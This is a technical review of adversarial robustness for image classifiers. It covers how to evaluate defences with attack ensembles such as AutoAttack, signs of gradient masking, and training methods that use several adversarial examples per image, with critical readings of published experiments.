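Some much larger published figures measure a different quantity. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate the dimension of the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, including images that look like noise. They start from random noise, follow the gradient until the network's confidence in the class reaches 90%, and measure how many directions the resulting images spread over. The dimension was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network,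 about 250 for the most robust networks, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, lower dimension correlated with higher robust accuracy.

The starting noise probably accounts for part of the first figure. If slight changes to the noise are enough to make a network confident, the finished images keep nearly all of the noise's variety. The figure of 3,060 was also measured without a limit on distance from any particular photograph, so it does not mean that an attacker could find 3,060 small orthogonal perturbations of one image.

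## Using several examples per input to test robustness

A perfect robustness test would check every perturbation within the budget. Evaluators instead make a limited number of attempts on each input, and count the input as robust only if all of them fail. With $N$ inputs and $A$ attempts on each, robust accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\prod_{a=1}^{A} c_{ia},$$

where $c_{ia}$ is 1 if the model still classifies input $i$ correctly on attempt $a$, and 0 if it does not. One error makes the whole product zero. The unchanged input counts as an attempt, so an image that the model gets wrong without any attack is not robust.

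### Why overlap between attacks matters

Suppose two attacks each fool a model on five of ten images. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%. If four of those images are the same for both attacks, together they fool the model on six images, and robust accuracy is 40%. It would be 50% if all five images were the same and zero if none were. A weak attack can therefore be a useful addition if it works on images where the others fail.

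If ten runs of one attack each had an independent 20% chance of success on every image, at least one run would succeed on 89% of images, since $1-0.8^{10}$ is 0.89. But an average success rate of 20% rarely means that every image has a 20% chance. If every run succeeds on the same fifth of the images, ten runs still succeed on only 20%. If half of the images have a 40% chance per run and the other half have none, ten runs succeed on about 50%. Tests on defended networks look more like the case where every run succeeds on the same images, since extra restarts usually succeed on few additional ones.

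A long list of attacks can also contain little variety. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports worst-case accuracy over clean images, FGSM, PGD with 20 steps, PGD with 100 steps and the Carlini–Wagner attack. FGSM and the two PGD attacks are versions of the same search method, so they probably fail on many of the same images. The paper also gives results for AutoAttack, whose component attacks differ more from each other.

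### AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in their 2020 paper *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so evaluators don't have to tune anything for each new defence.

The attack begins with 100 steps of Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD checks its progress at set points, the first after 22% of the steps. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size wasn't halved then. After each halving, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far.

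AutoAttack then runs Auto-PGD towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The untargeted form of this loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{j\neq y} z_j}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 5, 3 and −1 for cat, dog and bird, and cat as the correct class, the DLR is −2/6, or −0.33. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves it unchanged. The same multiplication widens the gap between cat and dog to 20, which leaves almost no cross-entropy gradient.

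Of the other two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with nine target classes. Square Attack makes random changes to the image without using gradients, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model.

The table shows the robust accuracy of five defended models under each attack. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer.

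| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, extra unlabelled images | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
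| CIFAR-10, bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On the model trained with unlabelled images, the targeted attack fools nearly every image that any of the four attacks fools, and the other three together add about one image in 10,000. On the bilateral model, FAB is strongest, and the others fool a further 1.8% of the images. Against k-winners-take-all, FAB fails on every image, while Square Attack, the only one that doesn't use gradients, does best. Combining attacks mainly protects the evaluator from relying on one that fails, and which one fails depends on the model.

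Croce and Hein also compared nine targeted runs with five random restarts of the untargeted DLR attack. The targeted runs were stronger on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by up to 12.5 points. There were almost twice as many of them, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. On MNIST, the untargeted restarts were stronger on six of nine models, which fits Gowal and colleagues' finding that starting points matter more on that dataset.

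For 48 of 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 of those it was more than 10 points lower. For the remaining model, the accuracy was within 0.03 points of the result from an evaluation that used 180 restarts of 200 steps.

Researchers sometimes drop part of the suite to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB because it was much weaker than the other attacks on the models under test. Leaving it out is reasonable for well-studied designs but riskier for new defences. FAB was the strongest single attack on five of Croce and Hein's 28 CIFAR-10 models with an L-infinity budget, and for four of those five, the original papers had overstated robust accuracy by more than 20 points.

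### What RobustBench adds

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to compare published defences. A WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million additional synthetic images leads its CIFAR-10 table for an L-infinity budget of 8/255, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The CIFAR-100 leader has 42.66% robust accuracy. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 list date from 2018 to 2024, so newer defences may do better.

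RobustBench ranks models by their best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest reliable figure from any evaluation, including attacks designed for a particular defence. The MeanSparse model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. It loses that place because its accuracy falls to 73.10% when Auto-PGD computes gradients using a smooth approximation of the defence's extra operation.

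Other entries fall further. A network containing a neural differential equation drops from 71.28% to 64.20% when the evaluator adds examples made on the network from which it was built. The k-winners-take-all model drops from 18.50% to 7.40% after one restart of Auto-PGD and 30 of Square Attack.

Adding another general-purpose attack achieves much less. For 11 entries, the original evaluation combined AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, which runs a separate attack for each wrong class, and this lowered robust accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 points. An evaluator with spare time will usually learn more by studying how the defence works than by repeating standard attacks.

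### Accuracy over a range of budgets

AutoAttack measures accuracy at one budget, so a model that does well at 8/255 might do badly at 12/255. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measure the whole range with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest successful perturbation. If $d_a(x)$ is the size of the smallest one that attack $a$ finds for image $x$, the ensemble keeps the minimum over all attacks. Robust accuracy at any budget $\epsilon$ is then

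$$\rho(\epsilon)=\text{the share of images with } \min_a d_a(x) > \epsilon.$$

Suppose one attack needs perturbations of size 2, 5 and 9 on three images, and another needs 6, 3 and 9. With a perturbation budget of 4, each attack alone fails on two images. The smallest sizes for the three images are 2, 3 and 9, so the two attacks together fail on only one. These three sizes also give the accuracy at any other budget, without running another attack.

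Scionis and colleagues built their ensembles from a pool of seven attack algorithms. A greedy procedure repeatedly gives more computation to whichever attack brings the largest improvement per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. They chose the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images each and totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

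Scionis and colleagues scored each ensemble by how close its whole accuracy curve came to the curve from the full pool. With 12,000 queries, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 held-out models under L2 and on 10 under L-infinity. For most models, the L-infinity scores differ by only a few tenths of a percent. Differences that small mean little, because the researchers estimated AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between ten budgets.

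At the budgets that RobustBench normally uses, the ensembles beat AutoAttack by an average of 1.5 points under L2 but were 0.2 points weaker under L-infinity, the most common robustness test. They still give more information about the model under L-infinity.

The experiment also measures how much extra runs help. When the number of queries under L-infinity rose from 4,000 to 12,000, 6,900 of the additional 8,000 went to restarts, and robust accuracy on the held-out models fell by 0 to 0.6 points.

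Model rankings depended on the perturbation budget. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places over the range of budgets. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of L-infinity curves that crossed beyond the usual budget, so most of the L-infinity rank changes probably happen at smaller perturbations. Rankings also depended on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under L-infinity ranked 16th under L2.

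More queries can only lower a defence's curve, so Scionis and colleagues save computation by rejecting a new defence if it already looks worse after 4,000 queries than an established one does after 12,000. This assumes that no better attack would lower the established defence's curve, which is itself only an upper limit. They also warn that their pool cannot fairly test defences that mask gradients, because it contains only gradient-based attacks.

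### Signs that the attacks are failing

A model can have high robust accuracy because it is robust or because the attack is weak. The most direct sign of gradient masking is a gradient that is zero at most pixels. Croce and Hein found such gradients in a CIFAR-10 model on which PGD barely worked. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, made the attack far more effective. The same model's accuracy was 81.30% on clean images, 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and 41.16% under the targeted DLR attack.

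Another sign is that an attack with less information about the model does better than one with more. Full access should never be a disadvantage, so if Square Attack or a transferred example succeeds on many images where PGD fails, PGD is not searching properly. Both k-winners-take-all and the differential-equation network show this pattern. A large gain from restarts is also suspicious, because one run usually finds adversarial examples for most of the images on which many runs would succeed.

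Averaging gradients can expose the same problem. *MUTEN* (Guo, Hu et al., 2021) attacks a model together with copies that have 1% to 4% of the weights or neurons in each layer altered. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255, adding one altered copy raised PGD's success rate by 32 percentage points, and adding ten raised it by 43. Copies that differed more from one another helped more. Such a large gain means the original gradient was a poor guide for the attack, even though the network wasn't designed to hide its gradient.

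Step size causes smaller errors on average. Croce and Hein tested six versions of PGD (three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models. With cross-entropy, the best version left a mean robust accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. Changing the loss to DLR made more difference, lowering these figures to 50.47% and 48.53%. Auto-PGD lost to a fixed step mainly on models where the largest step, twice the perturbation budget, worked best, and those defences masked gradients. If very large steps work best, an evaluator therefore has reason to suspect gradient masking.

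Running an attack with a very large perturbation budget is an easy way to check that it works. If the budget lets the attacker turn every image into the same grey square, accuracy should be no better than guessing, so higher accuracy means the attack is broken.

A test that measures robust accuracy reliably can also be useless for measuring variety. AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and stops attacking an image once one succeeds. In Scionis and colleagues' tests, it used an average of 192 queries per image on a model with zero robust accuracy, roughly as many as the first attack uses, and 6,691 on one of the most robust models. When most images fall early, the saved examples come mostly from a single attack, with one per image. To study the range of examples, an evaluator has to run every attack on every image, continue after the first success, and save each result.

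### Defences that use randomness

Some defences add noise or random transformations, so the model can give different answers to the same image. A single gradient then reflects only one random draw, and a perturbation based on it may fail on the next one. Attackers usually address this by averaging the gradient over many draws at each step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step, and made Square Attack accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 predictions. They left FAB out of this version because its examples lie so close to the boundary that a little noise can undo them. In seven of nine tests, the resulting accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure. One defence's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

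Randomness also complicates the scoring rule. If a model classifies an image correctly 90% of the time, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 predictions will be wrong, even without an attack. Counting any error as a successful attack would make almost every randomised model look easy to attack. The evaluator should fix the adversarial image first and then measure average accuracy over fresh draws of the model's randomness.

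The number of gradients to average depends on how similar their directions are. Suppose they all have the same length. If two draws have an average cosine of 0.5, the mean of 20 gradients has a cosine of about 0.98 with the true average. If two draws have an average cosine of 0.01, the mean of 20 reaches only 0.41, and it takes about 400 gradients to reach 0.90.

*DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes a defence whose gradients are nearly perpendicular under different noise draws. The defence adds noise to the input, trains small extra modules inside a frozen network, and applies a smoothing filter 50 times before classification. On CIFAR-10 it keeps 76.11% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack with only the two Auto-PGD attacks, compared with 46.99% for an ordinary TRADES network of the same design. Its accuracy is higher than the top RobustBench score, with a much smaller network and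 no additional training images.

The result could be genuine, but averaging too few gradients would also produce a high score. As Ye and colleagues averaged more gradients, the model lost accuracy without the filter, but accuracy stayed higher with it over the range they tested. They also report high accuracy under other adaptive and black-box attacks. Tests by other groups with many more gradients per step would help show whether the result is genuine.

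### Random resizing is not a set of different examples

Despite its name, the "input diversity" method that Xie and colleagues introduced returns only one image. Each attack step may randomly shrink the image and pad it back to its original size before computing the gradient. This is meant to help the final image transfer better to other models.

*The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) found that resizing can raise or lower the attack's success rate, depending on the model used to make the examples. Jiang and Chen ran a ten-step momentum attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255, then tested the examples on four other networks. Resizing at every step raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% when the source model was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the source was an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

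The adversarially trained source was better in both cases, but an evaluator who left resizing on would have measured attack success 10.3 points lower and overestimated the robustness of the networks under test. This result applies to transferred attacks and is not evidence against AutoAttack with full access.

On one target network, resizing added 13.0 points with an ordinary source, but subtracted 5.5 points when the source had been adversarially trained with a budget of only 0.5/255. The largest drop was 12.5 points, at a training budget of 2/255. With a different target, the budget at which resizing became harmful was less clear. The effect was also smaller on CIFAR-10, and close to zero on CIFAR-100.

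Jiang and Chen suggest, as a possible explanation, that resizing works by averaging out noise in the gradient. Slightly altering the image changed the ordinary ResNet-50's gradient a good deal (the mean cosine between the old and new gradients was about 0.64) but changed the adversarially trained network's gradient very little (about 0.98). If so, the adversarially trained network's gradient had little noise to remove, and resizing only pushed it off course. For a robustness test, one can simply run the transferred attack both with and without resizing and count an image as robust only if both fail.

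### What more examples reveal

Robust accuracy records only whether an attack succeeds on each image. Generating several adversarial examples per image can also show which mistakes the model makes. For example, a driving system might mistake one speed limit sign for another, or a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and robust accuracy counts either as one failure. Targeting each wrong class distinguishes the two, which helps anyone who knows which mistakes are dangerous. It is a separate question whether the number of reachable labels also predicts how well a model resists new attacks.

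There is more evidence about how much of the neighbourhood around an input fails. Olivier and Raj used adversarial sparsity, their measure of how much freedom an attacker needs, to compare defences that all have a robust accuracy of zero. Under L-infinity, reducing the image's colour depth barely changed sparsity, from 56.8 to 60.1. Blurring raised it to 77.7, and combining the two raised it to 86.6. Olivier and Raj suggest that this partial protection might help where perturbations are harder to make than in a laboratory, but they did not test this.

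Sparsity can also distinguish between models when attacks succeed on almost every image. With large L2 perturbations, an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one both had near-zero robust accuracy, but sparsity was more than five times higher for the adversarially trained network.

So far, the measure has been a poor guide to building better defences. Olivier and Raj tested ways of altering training images, without adversarial training. RICAP, which patches parts of several images together, gave the largest improvement, raising L-infinity sparsity from 56.8 to 105. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, lowered it to 50.8. But earlier research had found that CutMix was the best of these methods when combined with adversarial training and RICAP the worst, so choosing a method by sparsity would have led to the wrong one. Olivier and Raj think that the image changes may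 interfere with adversarial training.

Counting failures among random perturbations is not a substitute for testing with attacks. Olivier and Raj cite research in which robustness to most random perturbations was largely uncorrelated with robustness to attacks. They recommend keeping robust accuracy as the main measure for strong defences and using sparsity as a research tool.

### A reporting checklist

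A report on a robustness test should include:

- the norm, budget and pixel scale, the number of images, and the model's clean accuracy
- the loss, steps, step size, restarts and target classes for each attack, with the total number of gradient calculations per image
- robust accuracy under each attack alone and under all of them together, with the number of images that only one attack fooled
- the change in robust accuracy when the last restarts or targets were added
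- results from at least one attack without gradients and one transferred attack, with and without resizing
- an attack adapted to the defence, or a reason why the standard attacks are enough
- accuracy over a range of budgets, up to one large enough to defeat any model
- for a randomised defence, accuracy with several different numbers of averaged gradients, measured on fresh random draws
- for any claim about variety, whether the search continued after its first success, and how many valid examples and wrong labels it found per image

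## Training on several examples per input

Adversarial training usually uses one adversarial example of each image per update. A network that resists one perturbation of an image may still fail on others, so several research groups have trained on more than one example per image. Their results are hard to interpret because the attack strength, the number of training images and the amount of computation often change along with the variety of the examples.

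### Choices in building the training set

The approach that takes the least compute is to generate the examples once, against a network that has finished ordinary training, and then fine-tune the network on them. These examples become outdated as fine-tuning changes the network. Suppose the nearest misclassified point in some direction is 0.25 from the image. If fine-tuning moves the boundary to 0.30, the network classifies the old example correctly but still misclassifies points just beyond 0.30.

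Remaking the adversarial examples before every update keeps them matched to the network's current weights. With a seven-step attack, each update needs seven extra gradient calculations, so training takes roughly eight times as long. Remaking the examples also varies them without any special method, because over 100 passes through the data, the network trains on 100 examples made from each image, each against different weights.

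If an attack does return several examples at once, with losses $L_1,\dots,L_m$, training can use only the worst one or average over them all. Exponential weights cover the range in between:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\gamma L_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma L_j}}.$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives a plain average, and a very large $\gamma$ puts all the weight on the worst example. With losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.5 and $\gamma = 1$, the weights are 8%, 9% and 83%.

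In *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020) train on an average of this kind. Their method takes a random walk around each image. Each step follows the loss gradient, pulls the point back towards the original image and adds random noise, so the walk mostly visits nearby points with high loss. The training loss is a running average over the points visited. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the network reached 57.23% accuracy under PGD, compared with published figures of 56.8% for ordinary adversarial training with early stopping and 56.6% for TRADES.

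Adversarial examples for training can also differ in how far past the decision boundary they go. A tiny change to the weights is enough to correct an error at the nearest misclassified point, while a hard positive, which lies further past the boundary, needs a larger one. The choice of distance matters mainly for searches that stop at the boundary, since PGD normally uses most of its perturbation budget anyway.

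### The 2016 MNIST experiment

Rozsa and colleagues tested hard positives on LeNet, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. They trained three copies for 10,000 iterations with different random starts and made a fixed set of adversarial images against each one. They then fine-tuned each copy three times for 20,000 iterations, with the adversarial images in a different order each time, which gave nine networks for every type of training image.

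The table gives the average errors on the 10,000 standard test digits and on 70,000 held-out adversarial digits, 5,000 for each of 14 types. The hot/cold rows differ in the number of target classes and in whether the perturbation used the gradient's values or only its signs.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Error on clean digits | Error on adversarial digits |
|---|---|---|
| None (base network) | 0.937% | 64.21% |
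| FGSM | 0.790% | 31.06% |
| Hot/cold, signs, five classes | 0.733% | 29.29% |
| Hot/cold, values, five classes | 0.723% | 21.52% |
| FGV | 0.697% | 29.61% |
| Hot/cold, values, nine classes | 0.683% | 21.10% |
| Hot/cold, values, nine classes, scaled by 1.05 | 0.673% | 14.85% |

Rozsa and colleagues conclude that more diverse examples clearly improve training, and that hard positives improve it further. The results are in the expected order, but the experiment's design does not rule out several other explanations.

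The most serious problem is that Rozsa and colleagues made the adversarial test set by attacking the three base networks and never attacked the fine-tuned ones. The best networks' error of 14.85% therefore shows that they resist most of the old examples, but it doesn't measure how many new ones an attacker could find. Most of the old examples lay so close to the old decision boundary that shifting it slightly would correct them. Even the base networks got only 64.21% wrong, because each was tested on examples made on the other two as well as its own.

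The test set also resembles some training sets much more than others, because 12 of its 14 types are hot/cold images, one is FGSM and one is FGV. A network trained on hot/cold images had already seen the kind of perturbation that makes up most of the test, unlike one trained on FGSM.

The sets also differed in size, with about 340,000 images in the nine-class sets and 37,663 in the FGV set. A fairer test of variety would have compared the 37,663 FGV images with the same number of images spread over nine target classes.

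Increasing the number of target classes from five to nine nearly doubled the number of possible images per digit, but the adversarial error fell by only 0.42 points, from 21.52% to 21.10%, even though the test contained 20,000 examples aimed at the four added classes. Training on the extra targets apparently helped very little, perhaps because all hot/cold directions for an image share the same push away from the correct class.

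The two five-class rows compare gradient values with gradient signs most cleanly, because their targets are the same. Training with values gave an adversarial error of 21.52%, and training with signs gave 29.29%. The test again favours values, since 12 of its 14 types use them. On clean digits, the error rates differ by 0.01 percentage points, or one digit in 10,000.

Scaling the perturbations by 1.05 lowered the adversarial error from 21.10% to 14.85%, with the same targets and about the same number of images. The difference is 4,375 test images. The 10,000 scaled hot/cold images in the test could account for all of that difference, but the paper doesn't report errors by type. Rozsa and colleagues offer some separate support for hard positives. When they sorted the training images by PASS, those with intermediate scores gave better results than those with the highest or lowest scores.

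The drop in clean error also calls for caution. The change from 0.937% to 0.673% is about 26 fewer mistakes on 10,000 digits. The fine-tuned networks had trained for three times as many iterations as the base networks, and no control network received the extra iterations on clean digits alone. FGV's lead over FGSM is 0.093 percentage points, which is smaller than the spread of 0.122 points the paper reports for FGSM.

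The experiment is stronger evidence for training on adversarial examples instead of random distortions. Rozsa and colleagues generated a million digits with small random distortions, and only about 2.2% of them fooled the networks. Training on the full million gave the same clean error as training on the FGV images, 0.697%, but needed more than 26 times as much added data. The adversarial error was much higher, at 48.35%, although that test included no random distortions.

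### Fine-tuning GoogLeNet

For ImageNet, Rozsa and colleagues added about 250,000 hot/cold images that met the PASS cutoff to the roughly 1.28 million original training images. They fine-tuned a GoogLeNet on the mixture for 500,000 iterations of 80 images each, about 25 passes through the data. The fine-tuned network had a top-1 error of 30.552% and a top-5 error of 10.604% on clean validation images.

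The paper doesn't report the errors before fine-tuning. It gives the improvement as $2.07\times10^{-4}$ percent per added image for the top choice and $1.01\times10^{-4}$ percent for the top five. Multiplying by 250,000 gives 51.75 and 25.25 percentage points. GoogLeNet's original top-choice error would then have been about 82%, almost twice that of the weakest network in the same group's comparison of eight ImageNet classifiers.

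The most likely explanation is a misplaced factor of 100, from converting a fraction into a percentage twice. The gains would then be about 0.52 and 0.25 points, which is plausible for fine-tuning, but the explanation is a guess.

The error matters because Rozsa and colleagues use the gain per image to argue that hard positives are worth more than additional crops of the original images. They report a top-five gain from crops of $7.67\times10^{-6}$ percent per image with ten crops and $1.26\times10^{-6}$ percent with 144. If only the figure for hard positives is 100 times too large, crops give the larger gain per image in both cases. If all the figures are too large by the same factor, hard positives still rank above crops.

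The experiment also had no control that fine-tuned GoogLeNet for as long on the original images alone. The abstract says that fine-tuning made GoogLeNet more robust, but the experiment's results include only its errors on clean images.

### Learning a distribution of perturbations

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, replace the single worst perturbation with a probability distribution $p$ over all the perturbations within the budget:

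$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y) + \lambda H(p)\right].$$

The attack searches for a distribution $p$ with a high average loss, and training adjusts the weights to lower that average. The entropy $H(p) = -\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\log p(\delta)$ is larger when the distribution is more spread out.

The entropy term keeps the method from reducing to ordinary adversarial training. An average loss cannot exceed the maximum, so without this term the best distribution would put all its probability on the perturbation with the highest loss. If $p$ could take any form, the best choice would be proportional to $e^{L/\lambda}$, which is the earlier exponential weighting with $1/\lambda$ in place of $\gamma$.

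No computer can search over every distribution on 3,072 pixel values, so Dong and colleagues restrict the form. In the simplest version, each pixel value changes by

$$\delta_i = \epsilon\tanh(\mu_i+\sigma_i r_i),$$

where $r_i$ is a random number from a standard bell curve. The tanh function keeps the change within the budget. With $\epsilon=8$, $\mu_i=1$ and $\sigma_i=0.5$, draws of −1, 0 and 1 produce changes of 3.7, 6.1 and 7.2. The attack adjusts every $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ over seven steps and averages the gradient over five draws at each step. That makes 35 gradient calculations per image, five times as many as seven-step PGD.

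Dong and colleagues measured variety by attacking an ordinary network on 100 test images. Perturbations drawn from the learned distributions were 1.95 apart on average in L2 distance, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random restarts. The extra spread did not weaken the attack. With 20 steps and ten draws per step, the attack reduced a PGD-trained network's accuracy to 49.97%, compared with 50.03% for 20-step PGD.

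But the random numbers $r_i$ are independent from pixel to pixel, so the samples cluster around one central perturbation, and the distribution cannot represent two separate attacks that each need a coordinated pattern. Some of the extra distance may be noise on pixels that hardly matter.

Dong and colleagues tested the trained networks with a range of attacks and counted an image as robust only if it survived all of them. The next table compares ordinary PGD training with the simplest version of their method. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

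| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy, PGD | Clean accuracy, distribution | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 86.91% | 86.89% | 48.26% | 50.56% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 61.45% | 62.70% | 24.49% | 27.13% |
| SVHN, 4/255 | 95.07% | 95.70% | 73.38% | 75.55% |

The gains of two to three points come with little or no loss of clean accuracy. They also hold under an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, which is some evidence against gradient masking. The gain is smaller against a stronger baseline. When Dong and colleagues used a PGD recipe with early stopping and a better setting for weight decay, which keeps weights small, PGD training reached 54.20% accuracy under a 100-step attack and their method reached 55.01%.

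Two faster versions train a second network to generate the distribution for each image and estimate the gradient from a single draw per image. On CIFAR-10 they reached 50.04% and 49.81%, keeping most of the slower version's gain. Drawing several examples of an image at once therefore seems to matter less than training on examples from a broad distribution over time.

Dong and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in one of the faster versions. Robustness generally improved as the distributions became more spread out, then fell when $\lambda$ was too large. This is the paper's most direct evidence that variety helps, and that too much of it makes the attacks too weak.

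### A chain of examples across updates

Wang and colleagues adapted Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to produce sequences of adversarial examples, and also proposed contrastive adversarial training. They reason that one training update barely changes the network, so the next attack can continue from the last perturbation instead of starting again.

The method starts from a random point within the perturbation budget and takes a few attack steps. It updates the weights on the resulting image, then continues the attack from that image against the new weights. After several rounds, it moves on to other images. The method gets several examples from each image, but they lie along one path and each is used in a different weight update. The attack's loss also includes a correction for how much the network's output has changed since the previous round.

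On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Wang and colleagues compared the method with ten-step PGD training and "free" adversarial training, an earlier method that also reuses each batch for several updates.

| Network and training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18, PGD | 84.96% | 41.58% | 132 min |
| PreAct ResNet-18, free | 82.44% | 42.07% | 110 min |
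| PreAct ResNet-18, contrastive | 81.54% | 49.37% | 114 min |
| Wide ResNet-34, PGD | 87.11% | 48.4% | 2,602 min |
| Wide ResNet-34, free | 84.29% | 47.8% | 646 min |
| Wide ResNet-34, contrastive | 85.39% | 53.3% | 672 min |

Free training also uses successive examples of each image and takes about the same time, so reuse alone can't explain the five- to seven-point gap between the two methods. The altered loss is one possible explanation. But changing the loss can also cause gradient masking, and the comparison used only gradient-based attacks (PGD, PGD with momentum and a Carlini–Wagner attack). A test with AutoAttack would be more convincing.

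On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the method took a third as long as PGD training but gave robust accuracy about half a percentage point to one point lower, so the main reason to use it here is that it saves computation.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues bears on whether several adversarial examples of one image can replace examples of several images. They generated between 1 and 100 adversarial examples from each of 50 training images and added them to the normal training set. The competing methods, FGSM, BIM and PGD, could use a different source image for each example, up to 5,000 images. Robustness to a momentum attack with a budget of 2/255 was comparable across the methods.

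The result would look much the same if neither set of additions had much effect. Each source image also had a fixed total of 100 attack steps, so drawing 100 examples left only one step per example.

### Training with particles

*How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (Ding, Jin and colleagues, 2024) updates a group of perturbations, called particles, alongside the network's weights. The particles stay within the budget and follow the loss gradient with added random noise, which is the only thing that pushes them apart. Given enough time with fixed weights, they would visit each perturbation with probability proportional to $e^{\gamma L}$.

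The weights follow the particles' average gradient plus $\gamma$ times a covariance term, which gives more influence to particles with a high loss. If two particles have losses of 1 and 3 and $\gamma=1$, this term cancels the lower-loss particle's contribution and doubles the higher-loss particle's.

Ding and colleagues tested two versions on MNIST and compared them with FGSM training. The full version used 128 particles around a single image per update. The mini-batch version used 128 different images with one particle each, so it did not train on several examples of the same image at once.

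| Dataset and test budget | Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 128 particles, one image | 92.41% | 78.18% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | One particle each, 128 images | 99.28% | 95.86% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | FGSM | 99.44% | 98.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | One particle each, 128 images | 65.35% | 11.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | FGSM | 55.61% | 43.70% |

With 128 perturbed images per update, training worked far better when they came from 128 originals than when they all came from one. This is partly because a single digit gives little information about how the weights should change for all the others, which also explains the low clean accuracy. The experiment rules out only this extreme, since it didn't test intermediate splits such as four examples from each of 32 images.

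The particles were probably weak attacks as well. In the printed algorithm, each step adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2h}/\gamma$, where $h$ is the step size. The CIFAR-10 experiment set $h$ to the training budget of 16/255 and $\gamma$ to 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.35, compared with a budget of 0.063. If the code matches, about 86% of pixel values would land at a random end of the allowed range at every step, almost regardless of the gradient. Such examples are varied but close to random noise, and training on them gave little protection against PGD.

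### Training with RGD

*Rethinking PGD Attack* also trains networks on CIFAR-10 with RGD, the attack that adds up gradient values without clipping the stored perturbation. It uses a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tests the networks with a ten-step PGD attack.

| Network and training steps | Clean, PGD | Clean, RGD | Robust, PGD | Robust, RGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 5 | 84.41% | 76.35% | 29.32% | 44.67% |
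| ResNet, 10 | 79.41% | 78.35% | 38.15% | 47.16% |
| Wide ResNet, 5 | 89.83% | 86.17% | 37.86% | 52.15% |
| Wide ResNet, 10 | 80.53% | 86.04% | 48.33% | 52.19% |
| Small convolutional network, 5 | 86.85% | 82.72% | 26.00% | 42.76% |
| Small convolutional network, 10 | 82.10% | 82.63% | 41.35% | 43.03% |

The gains, of up to 16.76 points, are hard to explain given how similar the two attacks are. Against a fixed network with the same budget, RGD beat PGD by only 0.31 points after seven steps.

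Weak baselines more likely explain much of the difference. The five-step PGD networks have high clean accuracy but low robust accuracy, as expected if the training attack was very weak, perhaps because of a poor step size. On a Wide ResNet-34-10, the tuned PGD recipe that Dong and colleagues reproduced reached 86.41% clean accuracy and 55.90% accuracy under ten-step PGD. The latter is higher than every RGD result in the table, although the networks and training settings differ.

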